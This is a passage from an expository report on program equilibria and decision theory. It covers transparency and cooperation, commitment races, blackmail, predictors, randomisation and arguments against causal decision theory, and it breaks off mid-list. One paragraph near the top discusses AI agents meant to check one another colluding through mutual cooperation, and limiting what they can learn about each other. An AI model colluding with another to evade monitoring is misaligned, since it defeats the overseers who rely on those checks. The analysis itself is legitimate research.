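The two columns are further evidence that the amount of information revealed is a poor predictor of full cooperation. At a transparency of 0.5 and a caution of 0.8, the behavioural and syntactic maps both remove 1.5 bits of uncertainty, but only the behavioural map supports full cooperation. At a transparency of 0.1 and a caution of 0.5, only the syntactic map does.

Below the critical level of transparency, programs defect because a switch from one program to another changes the other player's belief too little to take it across its threshold. The switch is still detectable, since each of the eight programs produces a slightly different belief at any transparency above zero. For cooperation, a revealed fact has to constrain your act and be clear enough that the other player responds to it.

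Duclaux and colleagues have in mind AI agents whose job is to check one another, so they use mutual cooperation to represent collusion. They suggest that a designer might want to control how much such agents can learn about each other. The experiments are too narrow to show where the limit should be, because the critical levels depend on the eight programs chosen and all programs in a given run have the same caution.

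They also depend on the open question about proof lengths. The table assumes one answer, under which FairBot acts differently from DefectBot against three of the eight opponents and from CooperateBot against five, so a blurred view of FairBot looks more like a defector. Under the opposite answer, those two numbers swap. Full cooperation is then still possible at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency rises, and later returns. More information doesn't always help in that case, unlike in the model of Bachi and colleagues, where players never receive a misleading signal.

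## When does revealing itself make an agent worse off?

In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who knows nothing about you will defect. The worst he can do after reading your program is also to defect, so you risk very little by letting him read it. In other games, the other player can use what he reads to take something he would otherwise have left you.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table lists your payoff first.

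| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| You go straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma with 0 and 1 swapped, which changes your best reply to an aggressive player. You do best to defect against a defector, which leaves him with 1, but to swerve against a driver who goes straight, which gives him 3.

Suppose your program reads the other player's program, works out what it will do, and makes the best reply. If the other player knows this, he submits a program that always goes straight. Yours swerves, and you get 1. You would have done better if your program couldn't read his and he knew it. In the mixed equilibrium of the ordinary game, each driver swerves half the time and gets 1.5 on average.

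You could instead submit a program that swerves against an exact copy of itself and goes straight against anything else. If both players do this, both get 2, and neither can get more than 1 by switching. But carrying out the threat here leaves you with 0 instead of 1, whereas CliqueBot loses nothing by carrying out its threat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting is the best reply to a defector. Your threat protects you only if the other player sees it before he decides to go straight.

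### Racing to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents who care only about the consequences of their acts, not about how they came to face their options. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out his steering wheel wins.

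Each agent therefore wants to bind itself as early as possible, where "early" means before it has learned much, whatever the time on the clock. Once such an agent learns that the other driver has no steering wheel, it will swerve, so it has to bind itself before it finds out.

The race is another game of Chicken, with the same payoffs as the original. You can either bind yourself to go straight without looking, or wait and see what the other driver has done. If you bind yourself and he waits, you get 3 and he gets 1. If you both bind yourselves, you crash and get 0 each. If you both wait and then both swerve, you get 2 each. In the mixed equilibrium, the drivers crash a quarter of the time.

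A worse crash makes both drivers more careful. If a crash is worth −10, each binds himself only one time in twelve in the mixed equilibrium, and they crash once in 144 games. But that calculation assumes the players understand the stakes and each other's reasoning. Kokotajlo worries that the race rewards agents for committing before they understand either.

They may also disagree about what is fair. In one of his examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but one measures bullying by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have got. Suppose there is $10 to divide and the second player can't use more than $5. The Nash solution gives each player $5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky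 solution gives the first $6.67 and the second $3.33. If the first player has sworn to fight for its Kalai–Smorodinsky share and the second for its Nash share, they need $11.67 between them, so they fight even though neither meant to bully anyone.

Updateless agents are especially exposed to this problem because, as Kokotajlo puts it, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. To the objection that intelligent agents would see the danger, he replies that they would see it best after more thought, and the race gives them a reason to think less. He doesn't claim to be certain that the problem is serious.

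*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent can resist this pressure by not simulating the other party until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now defends only the weaker claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. I think the weaker claim is more useful, because not simulating the other party protects an agent from being bullied but doesn't make the commitments that two agents make this way compatible.

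### Refusing blackmail

A blackmailer also relies on the other side giving in. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine a researcher who has the source code of an AI system that trades stocks. He can release a computer virus that will cause a crash and cost each of them at least $150 million, unless the system sends him $100 million within 24 hours. Once the virus is out, a system that follows CDT pays, because it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. The researcher can tell this from the code, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it if the code had shown that the system would refuse to pay.

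The threat is a gamble for him too. He gains 100 if the system pays and loses 150 if it refuses, so a researcher who wanted only to maximise his expected money would need to be more than 60% sure of payment. (Soares and Fallenstein make theirs very risk-averse, so he needs to be surer than that.)

If the extortionist couldn't read a system's code, he would have to rely on how such systems usually behave. If more than 60% of them pay, he threatens them all, and one that refuses loses $150 million because he didn't know its policy. If fewer than 60% pay, he threatens none of them, including those that would have paid. Revealing its policy therefore helps an agent that would refuse and hurts one that would pay.

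How well a revealed policy of refusing works depends on the blackmailer's foresight. Let a be the probability that he threatens an agent who would pay, and e the probability that he threatens one who would refuse. On average, a policy of paying costs 100a million dollars and a policy of refusing costs 150e million. Refusing is cheaper if e/a is less than the demand divided by the damage, which is 2/3 here.

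In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail letter case, the blackmailer demands a thousandth of the damage she threatens to cause, and she always threatens agents who would pay. An FDT agent pays if the blackmailer also threatens more than one in a thousand of those who would refuse.

Good foresight helps the target only if the blackmailer acts on it. If she threatens everyone, e equals a, and a target who refuses just suffers the larger loss. A blackmailer might even commit to carrying out her threats before she reads anyone's policy, hoping that her targets will read hers and give in. If the target has already committed to refusing, both suffer the damage, as in the commitment race.

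A visible policy makes it easier to say what would follow if the agent decided differently. In the review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why an FDT agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses, instead of supposing a mathematical falsehood. Such agents could exist, so she wouldn't have to suppose anything impossible. And a blackmailer who reads policies before making threats responds to whether she is that kind of agent.

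### When the agent can predict the predictor

Being able to read the other party can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. Gary Drescher described a version, now called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It goes as follows:

1. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can reason about the agent's program in general terms.
2. The agent can simulate the predictor completely, so it works out the forecast before choosing.
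3. The agent now treats the forecast as a known fact that doesn't depend on its choice. Whatever the forecast is, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.
4. So the agent will take both boxes, whichever forecast it finds.
5. The predictor can work this out without any simulation. It forecasts two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. If it had not been able to work out the forecast, it could have treated the forecast as depending on its decision, taken one box and received $1,000,000.

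*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal model of this failure, credited to Vladimir Slepnev, and a second model in which the agent succeeds. In both, the agent goes down the list of payoffs, starting with $1,001,000, and looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to each payoff. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the box if it proves that the agent will take only that box.

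One party uses Peano Arithmetic and can search proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but checks only proofs up to a fixed length. ZFC is stronger, and it can prove that whatever Peano Arithmetic proves about the agent's choice is true.

In the successful model, the agent uses ZFC. It can't retrace the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. It therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof that either act leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

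In the other model, the agent uses Peano Arithmetic and can retrace every step of the predictor's search. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the box is empty, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so it still takes both. The predictor finds a short proof that the agent will take both boxes in either case, and leaves the box empty.

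A commenter on the post suggests that this second agent may be right to take both boxes, because its axioms can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. On this view, the agent has no reason to trust the forecast until it has checked it. But the commenter also finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield $0 and never proves that it would yield $1,000,000.

The same difficulty arises in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game from Soares and Fallenstein in which A and B each demand a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. Each gets what they demanded if the total is at most $10, and nothing otherwise. B can predict A perfectly, and A knows it. A therefore demands $9, and B, who foresees this, can do no better than demand $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor loses to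 the "dumber" agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to do best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. The agent-simulates-predictor problem is arguably not fair, because a weak predictor can follow some decision procedures but not others. But all real predictors are limited, so an agent can't dismiss the problem as unfair. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* makes the similar point that an agent may sometimes want to be predictable to those who simulate it.

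A comment on that post proposes that the agent commit to a policy early in "logical time", before it has done much reasoning, so that even a predictor with little computing power can tell what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would decide to take one box before working out the forecast. In the bargaining game, B could settle on demanding $5 before predicting A, and A's best reply would then be to demand $5. But if A doesn't realise that B has done this and still demands $9, neither gets anything. Committing early also means committing while knowing little, which is what makes commitment races dangerous.

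### Showing the rule and hiding the facts

An agent can show how it decides without showing everything it knows. Suppose you are selling a painting that is worth $100 to the only buyer, who will make a single offer. He thinks the lowest price you would accept is equally likely to be $40 or $60. If he offers $60, he gains $40 for certain. If he offers $40, he gains $60 half the time, or $30 on average, so he offers $60. If your minimum is $40, you get $20 more than you would if he knew it, because he would then have offered $40.

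You lose nothing by letting the buyer see that you accept any offer above your minimum, as long as the minimum stays hidden. But hiding it also causes deals to fail. If the buyer thought there was an 80% chance that your minimum was $40, he would offer $40 and gain $48 on average. A seller with a minimum of $60 would turn him down, although both could have gained from a sale.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study how programs could avoid such failures. In their main example, Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of some territory, and the two countries go to war if Country 2 refuses. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

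Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so a strong Country 2 expects 0.7 from fighting, a weak one expects 0.2, and neither accepts less. If the two types are equally likely, Country 1 gets 0.45 on average by offering 0.2, but only 0.3 by offering 0.7. It therefore offers 0.2, and there is a war whenever Country 2 is strong.

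A strong Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but it also has a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would find out which. Without an inspection, Country 1 doesn't dare to attack either place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, Country 1 would know where to strike. If that lowers Country 2's payoff by another 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.6, Country 2 keeps the inspectors out and fights.

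What Country 2 needs is a way to admit the inspectors only if Country 1 has bound itself not to exploit what they find. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model provides one, on these assumptions:

- each player has some private information, and everyone knows the odds of each possibility
- a player can prove what its information is or withhold it, but can't fake it
- each player submits a binding device that reads the others' devices, and then decides both what to do and whom to tell
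- the players can all see a random signal that they trust, which lets them coordinate

Their main result is a folk theorem. The devices can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others joined forces against it without revealing their own information. These include every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the example, Country 2 could disclose everything, and in return Country 1 would not attack and Country 2 would get a share of 0.8 if it is strong or 0.2 if it is weak. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.8 instead of 0.7, a weak one does as well as before, and Country 1's average rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

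The proof resembles the one for ordinary program games, except that the agreed devices also disclose their information to each other and keep it from anyone who submits a different device.

The agreement depends on proof of the information. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, devices could make commitments but couldn't prove private facts, so an agreement had to leave nobody with a reason to lie. Without proof, this agreement would give a weak Country 2 a reason to lie, because it would get 0.8 by claiming to be strong.

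Like CliqueBot, these devices recognise only exact matches, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more tolerant program. It extends Oesterheld's simulation-based program, and it discloses and cooperates if simulations show that the others do. Like his program, it sometimes cooperates without finishing its checks. It does so with a small probability ε at each level of simulation. An opponent can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

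Anyone who reads a program's full source code may also find the private information stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy code separate and showing only that part. Each agent could instead put a copy of itself in a sealed environment, where the copies read each other completely and report only what the environment permits. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the environment erases its contents.

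The paper presents all this as an ideal, since it requires more transparency and commitment power than present-day institutions and AI systems have. The theorem also leaves open which of the many efficient agreements the players should choose. Country 1, for example, would rather concede 0.71 than 0.8 to a strong opponent. If each country submits a device that accepts only its own preferred division, each device classifies the other as a deviator and the countries go to war. Conditional disclosure solves the secrecy problem, but the countries may still race to commit to their own terms.

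### What to reveal in which game

An agent can decide whether to reveal a fact by comparing what the other player would do if he knew it with what he would do if he didn't. The answer depends on the game.

| Game | Usually worth revealing | Usually worth hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, such as choosing a side of the road | The move you intend to make | Nothing |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | That you cooperate with those who cooperate with you | That you would cooperate regardless |
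| Chicken, if the other player can still change course | That you won't give way to aggression | That you would give way |
| Blackmail, if the blackmailer acts on forecasts | That you refuse to pay | That you would pay |
| Bargaining | The rule by which you make and accept offers | Your lowest acceptable offer, until the other side has bound itself not to exploit it |
| Pure conflict, such as a penalty kick | Nothing | Your move, and the seed if a program picks it at random |

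Someone who always makes the best reply to what she reads is an ideal partner when two drivers must choose which side of the road to drive on, but she is easy to exploit in Chicken. An agent whose program everyone can read in every game therefore needs a rule that distinguishes between these two kinds of game.

Hiding a fact also works only if silence doesn't reveal it. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a classic result from economics called unraveling, which says that under a range of conditions, people who can prove what they know end up acting as if everyone had disclosed everything. If Country 2 had no weak point and strong countries routinely admitted inspectors, Country 1 would conclude that any country that kept them out was weak. The weak point gives strong countries a reason to keep inspectors out too, so a weak country can refuse them without revealing that it is weak.

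## Can an agent beat a predictor by choosing at random?

An agent that shows others how it decides can still keep the result of a random draw to itself. In matching pennies, the simplest game where this matters, you and an opponent each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, you pay him $1; otherwise, he pays you $1. He can use anything he foresees about your choice against you, so you should choose at random, with equal odds. You lose nothing by telling him you do this, because he'll win half the rounds on average whatever he does.

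You could also let a program choose for you. Most programs produce random-looking numbers by repeatedly applying a fixed rule to a starting number, called the seed. An opponent who has read the rule but doesn't have the seed knows only your odds. If he also has the seed, he can compute all your moves, and you lose $1 in every round.

Random choices differ in who knows the odds and who can foresee the draw. The literature has no settled names for these differences, so this report defines two terms. Fair randomness is a draw whose odds everyone knows and whose outcome nobody can foresee or steer. The odds don't have to be equal. Hidden randomness is a draw that at least one party can foresee and another can't.

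| How you choose, with odds that both players know | Who can foresee the draw | Your average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Fair draw, 50–50 | Nobody | $0 |
| Fair draw, 60–40 | Nobody | −$0.20 |
| Program, 50–50, with a seed only you hold | You | $0 |
| Program, 50–50, with a seed he holds | Your opponent | −$1 |

Hidden randomness does not harm an agent here as long as the agent holds the seed. An agent that publishes its source code therefore needs to keep the part that sets the odds separate from the seed and from anything else that would let a reader reconstruct the draw.

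### Checking a draw that stays secret

Your opponent in matching pennies doesn't mind if your odds are lopsided, since he would profit from it. In other games, the other player needs to know that you are using the odds you promised. In one of the program equilibria described earlier, player 1 cooperated with probability 1/2 and player 2 cooperated for certain. If player 1 can choose her random seed, she will choose one that makes her defect, and player 2 will get 0. But if she proves her honesty by showing him her draw before he moves, and the draw is "defect", he will want to defect too.

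Cryptographers solve this problem by having her commit to a number before she reveals it:

1. Player 1 picks a long number at random and publishes a fingerprint of it. Anyone can compute the fingerprint from the number, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint or find a second number that fits it.
2. Player 2 names a number of his own.
3. Player 1 adds the two numbers. She cooperates if the sum is even and defects if it is odd.
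4. Once both have moved, she reveals her number. Player 2 checks it against the fingerprint, and checks her move against the sum.

She can't steer the draw because she fixed her number before she saw player 2's, and he can't predict it because he doesn't know hers. The draw is therefore random and hidden from him, with guaranteed odds. But the check comes after the moves, so it deters cheating only if somebody can punish her afterwards, or if the program she submitted carries out the steps itself and player 2 has read that program.

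### What a predictor learns about a coin-flipper

Nobody can hide a seed from a good enough predictor, but a predictor may still be unable to foresee the toss of a coin. Suppose you toss one in Newcomb's problem to decide whether to take one box or two. *How to formalize predictors*, a post on an online forum, lists three things that the predictor might learn:

- the odds, for example that you are 50% likely to take one box
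- an independent draw with the same odds, as if she tossed a second coin of the same kind
- the very draw that you will get

A commenter on the post distinguishes three kinds of predictor. One that reads only your mind knows only the odds, at least until you toss the coin. One that can compute the motion of your hand and the air around the coin knows how the coin will land, unless it is a quantum device. One that has already watched the whole history of the universe and is replaying it knows even the quantum outcomes.

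The second and third readings give the same average payoff in Newcomb's problem. Let x be the probability that you take one box. On either reading, the predictor forecasts one box with probability x, and your average is

x × 1,000,000 + (1 − x) × 1,000

With a fair coin, this comes to $500,500. If the predictor foresees how your coin will land, you get $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half. If she makes an independent draw, you get $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 or nothing, each a quarter of the time, which gives the same average. You get the million when she predicts that you will take one box, and the thousand when you take both, so the average depends only on how often each happens, not on whether they happen together. You do best with x = 1, so there is no reason to toss a coin.

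The two readings give different results in Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. Death has an appointment with you tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. He chose the city long ago by predicting where you would be, and you die only if you go there. Suppose you toss a coin to choose your city. If Death could only make an independent draw, you survive half the time. If he foresaw how the coin would land, he is waiting in the city it selects, and you die.

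*How to formalize predictors* favours the second reading, which lets you leave out the predictor and treat her forecast as another occasion on which you make the same choice, without knowing which occasion you are in. The first reading can leave you with no best policy. If the predictor fills the box unless you are certain to take both, a 99% chance of taking both earns $1,000,990 on average and a 99.9% chance earns $1,000,999. You can always earn more by moving closer to certainty, as long as you never reach it. The post rejects the third reading because it makes prediction too hard by requiring the predictor to foresee every source of randomness you might use.

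One commenter rejects the objection to the first reading, since a theory can rank the available options correctly even if none of them is best. They find the objection to the third reading somewhat convincing, because in practice people can easily build agents that resist this kind of prediction, but they would still like a theory that doesn't depend on that. Another commenter suggests working through all three readings every time to see whether the answer changes, and Death in Damascus is a good argument for doing so. The first two readings are more similar than they look, because a predictor who can make one independent draw can make many, and so estimate your odds as precisely as she likes.

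### Two quantum coins

*Cheating Omega*, another forum post, claims to do better than taking one box. You decide in advance to toss two quantum coins after Omega makes its offer. If both land tails, you take both boxes. Otherwise, you take only the opaque one. Omega knows your plan but can't foresee how the coins will land, so it predicts the more likely act, taking one box, and puts the million in. You then have a three-in-four chance of getting $1,000,000 and a one-in-four chance of getting $1,001,000, for an average of $1,000,250.

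You can raise your average payoff by making the two acts closer to equally likely. If you take both boxes with probability z, and z is below one half, you expect $1,000,000 + $1,000z, so you gain less than $500 over taking one box for certain. A less accurate predictor doesn't change the gain. If Omega reverses its forecast at random 1% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 and the two-coin plan is worth $990,250. If it reverses 49.9% of its forecasts, the figures are $501,000 and $501,250, and taking both boxes for certain is worth $500,000.

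The coins can be any devices, quantum or not, whose results the predictor can't foresee. A program that computes its "random" numbers from a seed won't work against a predictor who can run the program too.

The plan also depends on how Omega treats players who might take one box or both, which the usual story of Newcomb's problem leaves out. *Cheating Omega* assumes that Omega acts on the likelier forecast. A commenter on the post points out that a note in Nozick's original 1969 paper stipulates that the predictor leaves the box empty if it predicts that you will consciously randomise. Other commenters suggest that Omega could fill the box only if you are more than 99.95% likely to take it alone, or remove a share of the million equal to your chance of taking both. They also suggest that it could link the contents of the box to the coins by quantum entanglement, so that the box is empty exactly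 when you get two tails.

| When the million is in the box | Average from the two-coin plan |
|---|---|
| If one box is the likelier act | $1,000,250 |
| If an independent draw with your odds says "one box" | $750,250 |
| If your own draw says "one box" | $750,250 |
| Always, but reduced by your chance of taking both | $750,250 |
| Only if you are over 99.95% likely to take one box | $250 |
| Never, if you randomise | $250 |

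Taking one box for certain earns $1,000,000 under all of these rules. Under the 99.95% rule, you could earn slightly more on average by taking both boxes with a probability just under 0.05%, but the expected gain is less than 50 cents.

*Cheating Omega* objects that such rules change the game, but Nozick's original game already had a rule against randomisers. The post's retelling has no rule for them, so each row of the table is a different way of completing it. *Cheating Omega* also concludes that something is wrong with any decision theory that simply takes one box when quantum dice are available. An agent using updateless decision theory can easily answer this, because she compares complete policies, including ones that use coins. She will toss the coins under the first rule but not under the others. The trick is less useful to a causal decision theorist. Once the box is full and a coin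 has landed heads, she would still be $1,000 better off taking both boxes, so she won't follow the coins unless something binds her to.

### Dicing with Death

Tossing a coin is worth at most $500 in Newcomb's problem, but in Death in Damascus it may give you an even chance of survival. Arif Ahmed's 2014 article *Dicing with Death* bases a counterexample to causal decision theory on this. As *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) retells it, a merchant in Damascus offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin and send you to Aleppo on heads or keep you in Damascus on tails. Death has predicted whether you will accept, but he can't foresee how the coin will land.

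Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the fee for the coin be f. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she picks a city herself, Death will almost certainly be there, so either city is worth about 0. The coin gives her an even chance of surviving, so it is worth 5 − f. She therefore buys the coin at any fee below 5.

A causal decision theorist never buys it. Let d be her probability that Death is in Damascus. By her lights:

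- going to Aleppo is worth 10d
- staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − d)
- tossing the coin is worth 5 − f, whatever d is

The first two values add up to 10, so one of them is always at least 5. Whatever she believes about Death, one of the cities looks better to her than the coin, by at least the amount of the fee. Ahmed thinks she should obviously buy the coin, and concludes that causal decision theory is false. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use the case to argue for functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent considers what would follow if her decision function returned "Aleppo". Death would then have predicted Aleppo, so she pays for the coin.

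Defenders of CDT reply that the calculation stops too early. As the agent leans towards either city, she gains evidence that Death is there, and the other city starts to look better. On the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of deliberation, she keeps adjusting until she has no reason to lean further either way, which happens only when she is equally inclined towards each city and certain not to pay the merchant. Harper said that such an agent has turned herself into a chance device by reasoning. If that device is as good as the merchant's coin, she already has for free what the merchant is selling. James Joyce, more permissively, holds that an agent in this state may pick either city by any arbitrary tie-breaker.

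It now matters whether Death can foresee how she breaks the tie. Wolfgang Schwarz goes through the four possibilities in a blog post that borrows Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*. The table gives the average payoffs, assuming CDT recommends staying evenly torn.

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
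| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − f |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The CDT agent does better in the first two cases and worse only in the third, which is the one Ahmed has in mind. In that case her own tie-break is hidden randomness, because Death can predict its outcome and she can't.

Schwarz then argues that CDT doesn't really tell her to stay torn in the third case. While she is torn she can be sure of dying, so being torn is worth 0 to her, and each of the three definite options looks better. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, explains the arithmetic with a bet about pets. Tom and Tim are brothers, so they are either both cats or both dogs, and you think each is equally likely. You win $100 if you guess Tim's species correctly and lose $100 if you don't. Either bet is worth $0 on average. A friend proposes that you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if he is a dog. The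 average value of the two bets is still $0, but you are certain to lose $100 with this plan. You can't value a random choice by averaging the values of its options if the draw is correlated with what you are betting on. Similarly, each city may be worth 5 to an agent who is evenly torn, while letting her own predictable tie-break choose between them is worth 0.

Plommer aims this at philosophers who hoped to rescue CDT by letting agents adopt mixed strategies. It leaves CDT with no stable advice in the third case. An undecided agent wants to settle on something, an agent who has settled on a city wants the other city, and an agent who has settled on the coin would rather save the fee. Schwarz calls this "a little awkward" but finds it intuitive when the price is high. Suppose the merchant wants your arms as payment for the coin. If you are fairly sure you will pay, Death's location has nothing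 to do with where the coin will send you, so you could walk straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep your arms. Schwarz allows that deciding to toss the coin ranks highest if we rank the unstable states by how good each looks to an agent in it.

Lu's more direct defence questions whether Death could have the powers Ahmed gives him. Lu argues that Death can't extrapolate from your past, because you have never been in this situation. He could simulate your reasoning, but only up to the point where you are evenly torn, and what you do next looks random even to you. But a choice that looks random to the person making it can be predictable to someone else. If you break ties by alphabetical order, or by some quirk of your brain that you can't observe, a complete simulation of you will break them the same way.

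Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In the first, a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties watches your muscles until the moment you kick. A gadget can randomise the direction of your kick at the last instant but leaves a small scar on your hand, and clearly you should use it. In the second, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would now only give you a scar, because your choice can no longer affect where he dives. Lu also thinks Death is like the second goalkeeper. But if the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of ordinary kicks with his eyes closed and can't foresee the gadget, then players score about half the time with the gadget and about 1% of the time without it. The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists will fare badly here and blames the situation, as they do in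 Newcomb's problem.

### An offer that takes money from causal decision theorists

In both of these problems the agent meets a predictor by good or bad luck, and a causal decision theorist can say that he made the best of his situation. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which he doesn't walk away even though he could.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding $3, so he pays $1 for something worth 75 cents on average and can expect to lose 25 cents. An evidential decision theorist and an FDT agent both decline.

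A causal decision theorist buys a box. He can't affect what the seller did yesterday, so he judges how likely each box is to contain money by what he believes before he chooses. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one is full. He must therefore give at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of being full, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to him, and its price is only $1. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty.

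An extra step makes his loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer expects that on Tuesday he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by turning down both offers.

The seller can still profit if her predictions are much less accurate. If she is right with probability 1/2 + e, she can fill the boxes with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) instead of $3. With an accuracy of 51%, she could put in $2.02 and earn about a cent per sale. People are probably more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that looks for patterns in its opponents' moves. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

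If the seller expects the buyer to choose one box and puts money in the other, he can toss a coin to choose between them, find the money half the time and gain 50 cents on average. Game theorists usually assume that a player can randomise, but standard CDT never requires him to. To a causal decision theorist, a coin toss between two boxes is worth the average of their values, which can't exceed the higher value. If he values the boxes equally, he may toss a coin, but he may also take the first in alphabetical order, and then the seller can predict his choice. If she adds a cent to one of the boxes, he may not value them equally.

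A stricter version of the theory, ratificationism, does require the coin. It permits only choices that still look best once you know you have made them. If the buyer knew he would buy the first box, he would prefer the second, and vice versa. If he knew he would buy neither, he would conclude that both are full and want one. Only a 50–50 choice between the boxes meets the requirement.

The seller can respond as Nozick's predictor did, by leaving both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. She can't foresee how the coin will land, but she may be able to foresee his decision to toss it. No option then passes the ratificationist's test, because a buyer who knows that he will toss the coin also knows that the boxes are empty. The standard CDT agent may escape this version by declining to buy, if he thinks the seller has probably predicted that he will randomise. Oesterheld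 and Conitzer therefore also let the seller watch the buyer and take the money out if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it would now cause him to lose, so under CDT he doesn't toss it, and he faces the original problem again.

This kind of predictor responds to the buyer's odds as well as his move, which some people consider unfair. Whether it is realistic depends on how we interpret the predictor. If the seller can only make independent draws from the buyer's policy, she learns nothing from a single draw about whether he randomises. If he chooses 50–50, two draws differ half the time and ten draws all match only once in 512 times, so she could catch him quite reliably. She would probably miss a buyer who takes the second box once in a thousand times, but she would hardly mind, since he is almost as predictable as someone who never randomises.

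Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. The argument is strongest for agents who can't be unpredictable, such as a deterministic program whose source code the seller has read. A defender could say that no such program really follows CDT, but then CDT wouldn't apply to many of the agents that most need a decision theory. A buyer can also decline the offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if he considers a range of probabilities for each box, rather than a single one, and judges each option by the worst probability in the range. Either box might well be empty, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes still gives him $1,000 more under every probability in the range.

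### When one player can pay to simulate the other

The predictors so far have given up nothing to make their predictions, and most have used them against the agent. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study players who might both want the prediction to succeed. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can simulate it before she moves, which lowers her payoff by a fixed amount. The simulation may reveal the robot's exact move or only the probability of each move.

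In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if Bob's robot picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice wins every time with a simulation that reveals the robot's move, but gains no advantage from one that reveals only the odds. If Bob instead picks at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, either kind of simulation reveals the move. A random draw protects Bob only if the robot makes it after Alice has run the simulation.

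In the main example, Bob's robot asks Alice for a $100,000 loan, which it can use to make a $40,000 profit. Alice can trust the robot or walk out. If she trusts it, it can split the profit with her or run off with the loan. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's listed first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

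Without simulation, Alice walks out, because the robot would do better by defecting. If she can pay 2 to learn the robot's exact move, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends a defecting robot 2% of the time, and Alice simulates 80% of the time and trusts the robot without simulating the other 20%. She is willing to pay for the simulation because trusting without it carries a 2% chance of losing 100, an expected loss equal to the price of simulating. Bob is willing to send a cooperating robot because a defecting one gets 100 only in the 20% of cases when Alice doesn't simulate. On average, Alice earns 17.6 and Bob earns 20.

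If the simulation reveals only the odds, this cooperation falls apart:

1. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates.
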